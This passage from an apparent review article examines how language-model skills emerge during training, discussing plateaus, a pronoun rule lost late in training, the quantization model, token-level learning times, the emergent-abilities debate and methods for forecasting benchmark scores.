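Accuracy on some tests started far below chance. On one set of determiner–noun pairs, it was 21% at step 100 and 17% at step 200, then rose to 70% at step 500 and 90% at step 2,000. A model that predicts words only by their frequency would score below chance if the wrong noun was usually the more common one. This explanation would fit the early phase in which models learn token frequencies, but the researchers did not test it.

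Between step 100 and the point where unexposed pairs reached 80%, a few heads learned to attend to the deciding word. In one head, attention from the noun to its determiner rose by about 0.8. Different heads changed most for different kinds of grammar. As in the synthetic tasks, the skill develops along with sparse attention to the relevant word. But the comparison uses checkpoints from before and after the gain, so unlike the BERT study, it doesn't establish whether the attention or the skill came first.

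For most contrasts, the smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the largest. The researchers suggest that limited capacity leads a small model to generalise earlier. But the largest model, with 130 million parameters, trained at half the learning rate of the other two, which could be a simpler explanation for its slower progress.

### A pronoun rule that disappears

*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studied how a transformer with 11.5 million parameters chooses between "she" and "he". After "Sue cried because", the pronoun that matches the name is "she", but "he" is more common in the web text that the model trains on. The model counts as correct if it gives "she" the higher probability. "Tom cried because" is a control, since "he" both matches the name and is more common overall.

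By step 925, the model chose correctly on 94% of the prompts with girls' names. Between steps 3,500 and 4,400, it scored near zero on them and 100% on the control prompts. The mix of training text had not changed and still contained examples of the rule.

Li and Sreedhar also tracked the average margin

$$M=\ln p(\text{she})-\ln p(\text{he})$$

on a separate set of prompts with female cues. In the two web runs where the margin had become large enough to measure reliably, it crossed zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. The learning rate did not start to fall until step 3,080, so the schedule did not cause the reversal.

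Accuracy exaggerates the decline. At the end of training, the margin in the three runs on the full web corpus averaged −0.52 nats, so "she" typically still had about 60% of the probability of "he". Accuracy is near zero when most prompts have negative margins, even if those margins are small.

However, the model also changed internally. In runs that kept the rule, a single attention head in the last layer contributed 75–90% of the margin, and removing it erased the preference for "she". In the collapsed runs, no head was dominant, and the name's gender became hard to recover from the hidden state where the model predicts the pronoun. The model seems to stop carrying that information forward, but the measurements don't show whether a change in attention started the decline.

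During the dip in indirect object identification, a common pattern also overrode the right name, but the model recovered. Here the wrong preference remained at the end of training.

### How frequency affects survival

Li and Sreedhar trained the same architecture on TinyStories, where "she" follows a female cue about once every 600 tokens. The rule survived in all nine of these runs but in none of the nine runs on web data, where such examples were too rare for their main counting method to measure. Limiting the amount of distinct text changed how far the rule declined but not whether it survived.

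The two collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers edited only the pronouns in TinyStories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at three rates. The rule disappeared in all three runs when they changed every such pronoun, but it did not collapse in any run when they changed 43.7%, which left roughly equal evidence for each pronoun. They discarded the result for the middle rate because that edit also damaged unrelated skills.

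They then repeated the experiment with a second rule, the choice of "an" before a vowel, by replacing "an" with "a":

| Share of "an" replaced | Correct uses per incorrect use | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

When two thirds of the uses were wrong, the model first learned the rule and then lost it, as it had with pronouns on web text. When all were wrong, it never learned the rule. Accuracy on unrelated grammar stayed within 5 percentage points of its usual level.

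These edits show that the balance of evidence for and against a rule can determine whether a model keeps it. They don't isolate the effect of the rule's frequency, because each replacement removes one example of the rule and adds one against it. Deleting examples without adding contradictions would test frequency more directly.

Adding examples to the web text did not stop models from losing the pronoun rule. Li and Sreedhar inserted sentences with other girls' names, at up to three times the density of supporting examples in TinyStories, and no run recovered while still passing the controls. Concentrating the examples before the usual time of collapse didn't work either. One run reached 100% while it was receiving them but lost the rule again after they stopped. The test used different names and sentences, so the added examples may have taught the model about those names in those kinds of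 sentences without strengthening the general rule.

Whether a model keeps the rule also depends on its size. The rule appeared early in all the Pythia models they tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It later collapsed in those with fewer than 410 million parameters, most severely in the smallest, but not in the larger ones. All the models trained on the same text, so the rule's frequency alone can't explain the difference. A small model may lose a rare rule as it learns to predict more common patterns, while a larger one has room for both. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that skills compete for limited capacity.

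Li and Sreedhar also tried to predict which rules would be lost by comparing the number of examples for each rule with the number for its competitor. They recorded this prediction before counting, and it failed. The pronoun rule collapsed even though its ratio on web text was 6.94, higher than the 2.50 for "a" and "an". The counting method had missed many names, and a simpler count gave the pronoun rule a ratio of 0.46. The simpler count fits the result better, but they made it after seeing the outcome and have not yet tested it on new runs.

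Explanations of plateaus concern how a network reaches a solution, and when a task has only one rule, nothing in training pushes the network away from that solution afterwards. Other synthetic tasks can produce a switch between solutions, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, where a memorising circuit sometimes replaced an induction head that had formed earlier. To test whether the pronoun rule disappears in a similar way, researchers could train small transformers on two rules that agree on most inputs and conflict on the rest, varying the share of conflicts and the model size. Closely spaced checkpoints would also show whether attention to the deciding token weakens before the model starts to rank the wrong answer higher.

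## Why the total loss looks smooth

Because the total loss averages over all tokens, sudden falls that come at different times for different tokens can blend into a gentle slope.

Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 tokens falls by 2 nats during one stretch of 100 steps and is otherwise constant. If these drops come one after another over 100,000 steps, the mean loss falls by only 0.002 nats per 100 steps, and its graph is practically a straight line. If 50 of the drops happen during the same 100 steps instead, the mean falls by 0.1 nats in that stretch, and the curve visibly bends.

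The induction bump would then occur because the model learns to predict many tokens at once. Predicting any token by copying from earlier in the text depends on the same circuit, so the loss on all such tokens falls when that circuit forms. A model could learn a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 just as abruptly, but a drop of 2 nats on that token would lower the mean loss by only 0.0002 nats.

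A smooth total loss is not evidence that it hides sudden drops on individual tokens. If the loss on each of 1,000 tokens fell steadily by 0.00002 nats per training step, the mean would fall at the same rate. Researchers have to follow single tokens or small groups of them to distinguish sudden drops from steady improvement.

### The quantization model

An influential version of this idea comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens that benefit from the $k$-th quantum, and $L_n$ is the loss after the network has learned the first $n$, the model says that

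$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},\qquad L_n-L_\infty\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss after it has learned all of them. With $\alpha=0.4$, halving the remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many quanta. Each gain is sudden, but the later ones affect so few tokens that the curve looks smooth.

To predict loss over training, Michaud and colleagues also assume that a quantum half as common as another takes twice as long to learn. The remaining loss after $S$ steps is then proportional to $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

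They tested this on 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network received 100 bits and had to say whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. Extra bits indicated which puzzle to solve, and the most common puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. On fresh data, the loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common puzzle to the least common, and the mean loss fell smoothly.

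The network had one hidden layer and no attention, so a slow search by attention heads can't have caused these plateaus. The predicted timing was only roughly right. Rare puzzles took less extra time than in the model, and the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45, while the formula gives 0.29.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the training exponent. It proposes a "Domino" model for optimisers that adapt the size of each step, in which the time to reach the $n$-th skill is proportional to $n$. For Pythia, however, both models overestimate the exponent. The way loss falls with model size gives $\alpha\approx0.083$, from which the quantization model predicts a training exponent of 0.077 and the Domino model predicts 0.083, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. The smaller Pythia models may run out of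 capacity, which neither prediction takes into account.

The evidence for discrete skills is weaker for language than for the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of finished Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but the loss on most fell at several. The researchers suggest that tokens in the second group depend on several quanta, and call them polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

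They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each would change the model's weights in training, expecting each group to represent one skill. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, reasonably close to the expected −1.08. But the same method gave about −1.1 on the puzzles, where the true exponent was −1.4. An error that large makes the agreement for language hard to interpret.

Performance on a task can jump from smaller to larger models and still improve gradually during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined tasks with such jumps and found that models learned them gradually within a run.

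### Learning times of single tokens

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) reports how the losses of individual tokens change during pretraining. It treats each occurrence of a token in a text separately, because the same word can be easy to predict in one sentence and hard in another. The study covers more than 110 runs. The largest models had 6 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, while the run with the most data trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens.

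The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to each token's loss:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma\big(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)\big)\big]$$

The loss of token $i$ falls by $\Delta_i$ in total and ends at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the centre of the fall, and $\lambda_i$ describes how sharp the fall is. The middle 80% of the fall takes $4.4/\lambda_i$ units of training time. $\Delta_i$ can be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises.

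In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average of the fitted curves closely matched the actual loss. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones, with the counts approximately following a power law. When the researchers aligned the centres of the curves, the drops in loss had similar shapes for early and late tokens.

They could therefore approximate the slope of the total loss from two ingredients, the distribution of learning times $p(\tau)$ and one average fall. If $g$ is the rate of loss reduction during that average fall, then

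$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The total loss falls faster when more tokens are near their learning times. The slope reconstructed from these learning times closely followed the measured slope. In four smaller runs, which used 19-million-parameter models and different mixtures of text and vocabularies, the reconstruction explained between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

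Learning times also follow a plausible order. The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text early on average, and those in reasoning text and code late. It learned rare tokens later than common ones, and tokens that needed a long context later than those it could predict from a few preceding words.

The reconstruction also worked when Wang and colleagues replaced training time with the amount of training data or with model size. But each point then comes from a separate run with its own tuned settings, so a sudden fall shows only a difference between finished models.

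### Changing when tokens are learned

If learning times determine how fast the loss falls, training on text the model is about to learn should make it fall faster. To test this, Wang and colleagues estimated the learning times of a billion tokens in a reference run of a 290-million-parameter model. They ranked passages by the share of tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on separate validation text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

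This makes learning times useful for choosing data, but it doesn't establish that learning is stepwise. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted a power law, which has no sudden fall, to the loss of each whole passage and gave more weight to the passages predicted to improve most. The speedup was about 12%, even though the method didn't locate any steps. This doesn't contradict their theory, because a passage's loss can follow a smooth curve even if its tokens are learned in steps.

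Their synthetic experiment tests more directly how separate transitions add up to the total loss. A transformer learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, and only the final answer counted towards the loss. No example was repeated. The loss on a typical answer stayed at the level of guessing, then fell to nearly zero, and the model learned shorter expressions first. When all lengths were equally common, the total loss fell in a nearly straight line rather than following a power law. The shape of the total loss thus depended on the mix of difficulties.

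The researchers also resumed this run at three points and gave more weight to examples that the model was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast as with the unchanged mixture. It learned individual answers earlier, but the loss on each fell no more sharply.

### What the sigmoid fits leave open

A sigmoid fit produces a centre and a width even for a token that improves gradually. If a token's loss falls in a straight line from 4 nats to 2 over 100,000 steps, a sigmoid between the same two values can stay within 0.2 nats of that line throughout. The fit would give a learning time of 50,000 steps, although nothing special happened then. Only the width would show that the decline was gradual, because the middle 80% of the fitted fall would take about 90,000 steps.

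Wang and colleagues considered whether individual tokens follow power laws, but rejected this based on example curves. They did not fit a power law or any other rival curve to each token, or report how many tokens the sigmoid fits poorly. They showed fifty further examples from across training, but selected them for their strong signal, so we can't tell from them how common gradual learning is.

This objection remains despite the match to the total slope, which mainly tests whether early and late tokens improve by similar amounts over similar numbers of steps. Gradual falls with similar shapes could produce the same match. Noise could also create false learning times, since a sigmoid fitted to the loss of a token that never improves will follow a chance dip or rise. These false falls and rises would largely cancel in the average, so the total could still match.

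Repeated runs provide better evidence of real steps. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the same token's loss fell at a similar time in three runs with different seeds, whereas chance dips would not line up across runs. It is unclear how far this extends to other tokens, because Pythia runs with different seeds can differ widely in when they first answer a given prompt correctly. The researchers have released the loss curves of a million tokens, so others could fit sigmoids and rival curves to some of the checkpoints and compare how well each predicts the rest.

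Even a fall that takes up only 5% of a 300-billion-token run can last 15 billion tokens, longer than the entire training of the small models in which Olsson and colleagues studied the induction bump. The learning rate in the 300-billion-token run rose for the first 30 billion tokens, and induction heads would normally have formed by then. Since the power law for the total loss holds only after an initial period, it probably describes training after the bump.

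Even if most tokens are learned in steps, these steps need not come from attention or from saddles. Wang and colleagues did not measure attention, and the puzzle network showed similar plateaus without attention. Tokens that need long contexts could be learned late because the search for the right position is slow, or equally because long-range patterns are rarer in the training text. Researchers could test the role of attention by applying attention patching to many tokens with known learning times, using checkpoints from just before and just after each fall in loss. If patching helped with only a small share of the tokens, most steps would need another explanation.

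### Hidden breakthroughs

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues looked for a sudden change in a skill they had chosen in advance, grammar. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) searched for sudden changes without choosing a skill beforehand. They also allowed for tokens that depend on several skills. The loss on such a token might be smooth for the same reason the total loss is.

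Their method, POLCA, divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in the space of the model's weights. For a token $x$ and a direction $b$, the contribution between two checkpoints with weights $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ is approximately

$$\big\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big\rangle\,\big\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\big\rangle$$

The first factor is how strongly the token's loss responds to movement in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved. The researchers added a correction for curvature and used the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They added up each token's contributions over training and grouped tokens whose running totals followed similar curves. A breakthrough counts as hidden if it begins after the ordinary loss curve has become flat.

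They first tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One skill it needs is carrying a 1 from one digit to the next:

| What the researchers grouped tokens by | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss change due to single weights | 79% | 2% |
| Loss change along chosen directions | 97% | 36% |

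Ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the carries. With POLCA, the researchers found a group made up almost entirely of carries.

They then trained a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and applied the method to it. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its loss along one direction fell suddenly, while its ordinary loss stayed smooth.

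When Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped the language model's tokens by ordinary loss, they saw no breakthroughs except very early in training. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the loss on single tokens drops sharply at points throughout pretraining, because the losses on tokens that depend on the same skill should then drop together and form visible groups. The difference could come from the much smaller model, or from tokens that share a skill but are learned at widely different times.

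A sudden fall along one direction is also weaker evidence than a sudden fall in loss, because a rise along another direction can cancel it and keep the model's prediction from changing abruptly. The second factor in the formula is the same for every token, so rapid movement in the weights can bend many tokens' curves at once. The researchers also discarded directions along which the average loss rose and, for each remaining direction, the tokens whose loss rose along it. In the language model, this removed about half of the tokens per direction on average. The remaining groups show that the method can find meaningful patterns, but not how often pretraining suddenly changes what a model can predict.

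### Number representations that grow smoothly

Some structures show no sign of sudden change even when researchers measure them separately from the total loss. In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues examined how a transformer with about 300 million parameters represents the numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token. They trained it on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text.

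In many language models, the embeddings of numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Fu and colleagues measured the strength of these patterns during training. They also tested whether a linear classifier could tell from a number's embedding whether the number was even, or what its last digit was. The second test matters because an LSTM's embeddings had strong repeating patterns, yet the classifier did no better than chance on them. In the transformer, both measures rose smoothly throughout pretraining, without a plateau followed by a jump.

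The model may learn gradually because even a short context gives it some of the information it needs. When Fu and colleagues limited the context to two tokens, the classifier for the last digit scored 41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score rose to 52 with eight tokens, 72 with 64 tokens and 85 with the full 1,024. A model can therefore learn part of the structure from neighbouring words alone, and more of it as it uses more context. The three-bit puzzles don't allow such partial gains, so abrupt learning is more likely there.

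But both measures combine 1,000 numbers, so the argument about averages also applies to them. The embeddings of these numbers could each improve suddenly, but at different times, and still produce a smooth overall curve. Tracking the embeddings of individual numbers through training would show whether this happens.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which usually span several tokens, accuracy rose smoothly to nearly 100% with both optimisers, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Muon. With numbers of up to three digits, the result depended on the optimiser and the seed. In one AdamW run, accuracy on new sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while in the other it never rose above chance.

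The three-digit task has only about 500,000 different sums, and the models saw each of them roughly 1,000 times. The jump came after the model had learned its training examples, so it is grokking rather than a plateau on fresh data. The smooth result for longer numbers shows that synthetic tasks don't always produce a visible plateau, even in a transformer trained from scratch.

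## What this allows one to forecast about larger models

The synthetic tasks explain how the loss of a single network can stay flat and then fall as training continues. Forecasts about large models are usually about something else, such as whether the next model will solve problems that current ones can't. Researchers use the term "sudden gain" for at least three different events:

| Event | Each point on the graph | What differs between points |
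|---|---|---|
| A change within one training run | A checkpoint of one model | The amount of training and the learning rate |
| A difference between model sizes | A finished model from one family | Size, and often the amount of text |
| A benchmark jump between released systems | A product | Almost anything, including the data, later training, tools and the test procedure |

### From one training run to models of different sizes

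A plateau within a run produces a jump between model sizes only under a further assumption, the simplest being that larger models leave the plateau earlier and so are the only ones to learn the skill before training ends. In the smaller Pythia models, skills do appear earlier on average as size increases, but induction heads start to form at about the same step in models of all sizes. When the timing doesn't depend on size, finished models would show no jump unless the larger ones also trained for longer.

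Limited capacity can produce a jump in performance between model sizes without any loss plateau. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Shallower models would fail however long they trained, and a deeper one could succeed even if its loss fell gradually.

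Both effects may occur in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Networks that could add longer numbers than those in training first appeared at three layers when the team increased depth, and at two attention heads per layer when it increased width instead. Failure remained the most common result until the networks were larger still. Someone who trained one network per size would probably overestimate the smallest size that can learn the skill.

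### What the mechanisms can forecast

The most specific forecast is when induction heads, a known circuit, will begin to form, which one can roughly predict from batch size and context length before training starts. Models in which they form earlier are not necessarily better, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the final loss neither rises nor falls consistently with the time of formation.

Researchers can also measure progress towards a known attention pattern before the skill appears. On the moving-window sum, the share of attention on the correct inputs grows while the loss is still on its plateau. For the Pythia skills, however, Baherwani and colleagues took the useful patterns from a checkpoint that already had the skill, so their patching experiment can only help explain a jump after it has happened.

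A measure that needs no target pattern is the entropy of a head's attention:

$$-\sum_j \alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight on position $j$. Uniform attention over 16 positions has an entropy of 2.8 nats, and attention to a single position has an entropy of zero. On the linear-map task, Baherwani and colleagues saw the entropy of two heads drop sharply at the same time as the loss on one output fell, so the drop gave no early warning. A drop in entropy shows that a head has become more selective, but not what it has become useful for, since entropy also falls when a head learns to attend to the first token of every text.

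A third possible forecast is the chance that a new run will succeed. Zhao and colleagues recommend estimating this separately from the performance of successful runs, because the two can move in different directions. In their counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Estimating a probability takes many runs. If three of ten runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability of success is about 7% to 65%. Developers can afford to train a small model ten times, but rarely their largest. They would have to extrapolate the probability from smaller models and could check that estimate against only one outcome.

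None of these methods identifies an unknown skill in advance. Researchers could devise the prefix-matching score because they already knew what an induction head does, and a success rate requires a test that defines success. Kangaslahti and colleagues' search for hidden breakthroughs doesn't require a chosen skill, but it compares checkpoints from training that has already happened. Safety researchers can therefore look for early signs of a particular dangerous ability only after someone has described it well enough to test.

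### Emergence with scale

Much of the debate about jumps between model sizes began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper measures scale mainly in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

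GPT-3 models scored near zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication over several orders of magnitude of compute. Performance then rose sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, in a model with 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA family, the rise came at about $10^{23}$ FLOPs, five times as much. The scale required for an ability is therefore not fixed, and Wei and colleagues say better data could lower it.

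Another of their examples shows how a model's failure can mislead forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later scored above chance when scaled from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

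Wei and colleagues also saw that the choice of metric could hide gradual progress. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, the loss on the right answer was already improving. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a long sequence of tokens.

### A smooth gain that looks abrupt

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave the metric a much larger role. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of getting all $n$ tokens of an answer right is

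$$p^n$$

For an answer of ten tokens, a steady rise in accuracy per token gives these results:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of right tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |

Each row adds one correct token per answer on average. The score for complete answers rises by half a percentage point between the first two rows and by 24 points between the last two. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, a model with 60% accuracy per token has a 55% chance of getting every complete answer wrong, so it may appear to lack the skill.

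Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps became smooth improvements when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance on complete answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

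The formula is an approximation, because errors within an answer are not independent. If a model gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, an accuracy of 80% per token means that 80% of its answers are right, instead of the 11% that the formula predicts. This matters for skills such as carrying in addition, where a single mistake can make several digits wrong. The formula also can't explain the jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia, because each of their prompts requires only one token.

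### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. Performance improved from the beginning on eight of the tests, but on the other four it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed.

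The four tests included MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On MMLU, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that a jump on MMLU remained when they used a metric based on probabilities.

A continuous metric can itself mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show smooth progress in LaMDA models. For a question with $k$ options, it is

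$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-\hat y_j)^2$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a model always gives option A a probability of 1, and each of four options is right equally often. Its average Brier score is 1.5. If it learns only to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, although it knows no more about the answers. Du and colleagues did see the Brier score improve before the threshold on their tests, and they warn that such a decrease doesn't always mean progress on the task. Some of the smooth progress in LaMDA could have the same cause.

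These results weaken the claim that metrics explain every jump, but they don't establish that language models go through plateaus like those on synthetic tasks. After the threshold, performance in Du and colleagues' models rose gradually, and their checkpoints, about 43 billion tokens apart, were too widely spaced to show whether individual components changed quickly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer metric shows continuous progress. For forecasting, it matters more whether the finer metric predicts when the ability becomes useful.

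A loss threshold helps with forecasting once a model has crossed it. If one model's MMLU score began to rise at a loss of 2.2, that suggests the score of another model trained on the same text will begin to rise when its loss reaches 2.2. But developers can't locate the threshold from models whose loss is still above it. The threshold also depends on the tokenizer, because splitting words into more pieces changes the average loss per token without changing what the model can do.

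Some sudden changes in pretraining happen at different losses in models of different sizes. Induction heads, for example, start forming at nearly the same step regardless of model size, but larger models usually have a lower loss by that step. A loss-based rule that works for exam questions therefore may not predict when a particular circuit forms.

### Finetuning as an early test

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold using only models that had not yet crossed it. They finetuned these models by training them further on examples of one task. Finetuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and with more finetuning data, improvement began in still weaker models.

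They described performance on a task as flat up to a bend and rising in a straight line afterwards:

$$\text{performance}=A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B,\qquad E(D)=k\,(\ln D)^{a}+C$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of finetuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which performance starts to rise. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the data. They measured how $E(D)$ changed as they reduced $D$, then extrapolated to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

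In tests with the OpenLLaMA family of open models, the method predicted the bend to within 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks, which included MMLU and GSM8K. In some cases, the models used for the prediction were trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear without finetuning.

This approach resembles the experiments in which training small language models on synthetic data first made in-context repetition appear sooner. In both, extra training shows that a model is closer to a skill than its ordinary answers suggest. But finetuning requires data for that skill. MMLU has no formal training set, so Snell and colleagues finetuned on its test questions and measured performance on its validation questions. Someone looking for an unfamiliar ability would have no such questions to finetune on or test with.

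### How well benchmark forecasts work

Since 2025, researchers have reached opposing conclusions about whether benchmark scores follow predictable trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. A task can therefore be hard to forecast even if its scores never jump.

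Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend depends on how researchers run the test. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, one project found a clean trend. Another project, which used fewer answer options and differed in other details, found an irregular one. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, one project found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues drew their evidence from two existing projects, so the 39% is not an estimate for benchmarks in general.

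Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. They found that accuracy $Q$ follows a simple law in the training compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

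For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. The law predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K.

The law has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' example. In that example, the chance of getting $n$ tokens right is $e^{-n\times\text{loss}}$, so if the loss on each token falls as a power of compute, the negative logarithm of that chance does too. A graph of the chance can show a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, even though one formula describes the whole curve.

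However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their result therefore doesn't imply that it is easy to forecast when a skill will first appear, which is the problem Snell and colleagues set out to solve. Forecasting further progress on a skill that models already show is much easier. Differences in method probably explain some of the remaining disagreement with Lourie and colleagues, who used pretraining loss as the predictor and compared models trained on different collections of text.

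*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries not to choose a formula in advance, because tasks scale so differently. It still calls reliable prediction of benchmark performance a challenge.

### Giving small models part of the answer

A newer method gets information from models that score near zero by giving them varying amounts of help with each problem. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models the beginning of a worked solution, showed them the solution with some words hidden, or combined the models' predictions with those of a stronger model. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that failed without it.

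They then fitted one curve to compute $C$ and the amount of help $H$:

$$\text{accuracy}=\max\Big(F,\;B+(M-B)\,\sigma\big(\beta_1\log_{10}C+\beta_2H+\beta_3\big)\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. $F$ is the score that weak models get, and $M$ is the highest score the curve can reach. $B$ and the three $\beta$ values are also fitted constants. The formula assumes that help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. To forecast a large model's unaided score, the researchers enter its compute and set $H$ to zero.

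The main test used Delphi, a family of models trained on one recipe at different scales. It used models with at most $10^{20}$ FLOPs to forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the real score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints was off by 13 points. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

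Random seeds made a large difference here too. With the stronger model as helper, forecasts for Delphi were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged over the available seeds at each scale, usually three, and by 10.2 points when they used only the original seed. So even a good formula can give a poor forecast if it relies on a single run at each small scale.

The main comparison leaves out cases in which the largest model also scored zero. These cases matter for a practical warning system because they could reveal false alarms. Converting help into compute at a fixed rate may also fail for some skills. A model that has seen most of a solution may only need to copy a number or do one sum, whereas solving the problem alone may require a circuit it hasn't formed. Accuracy with hints could then rise smoothly without showing when that circuit will form.

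Hints, like the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues copied from later checkpoints, give the model something it lacks so that researchers can test whether it can do the rest. Both methods require knowing the target, which for hints means having a set of problems with correct worked solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve.

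None of these benchmark forecasts uses attention patterns, repetition in the training data or sequence length, so their success or failure is weak evidence for or against the explanations drawn from synthetic tasks. To test those explanations at this scale, researchers would have to check whether adding one of those quantities improves a forecast.

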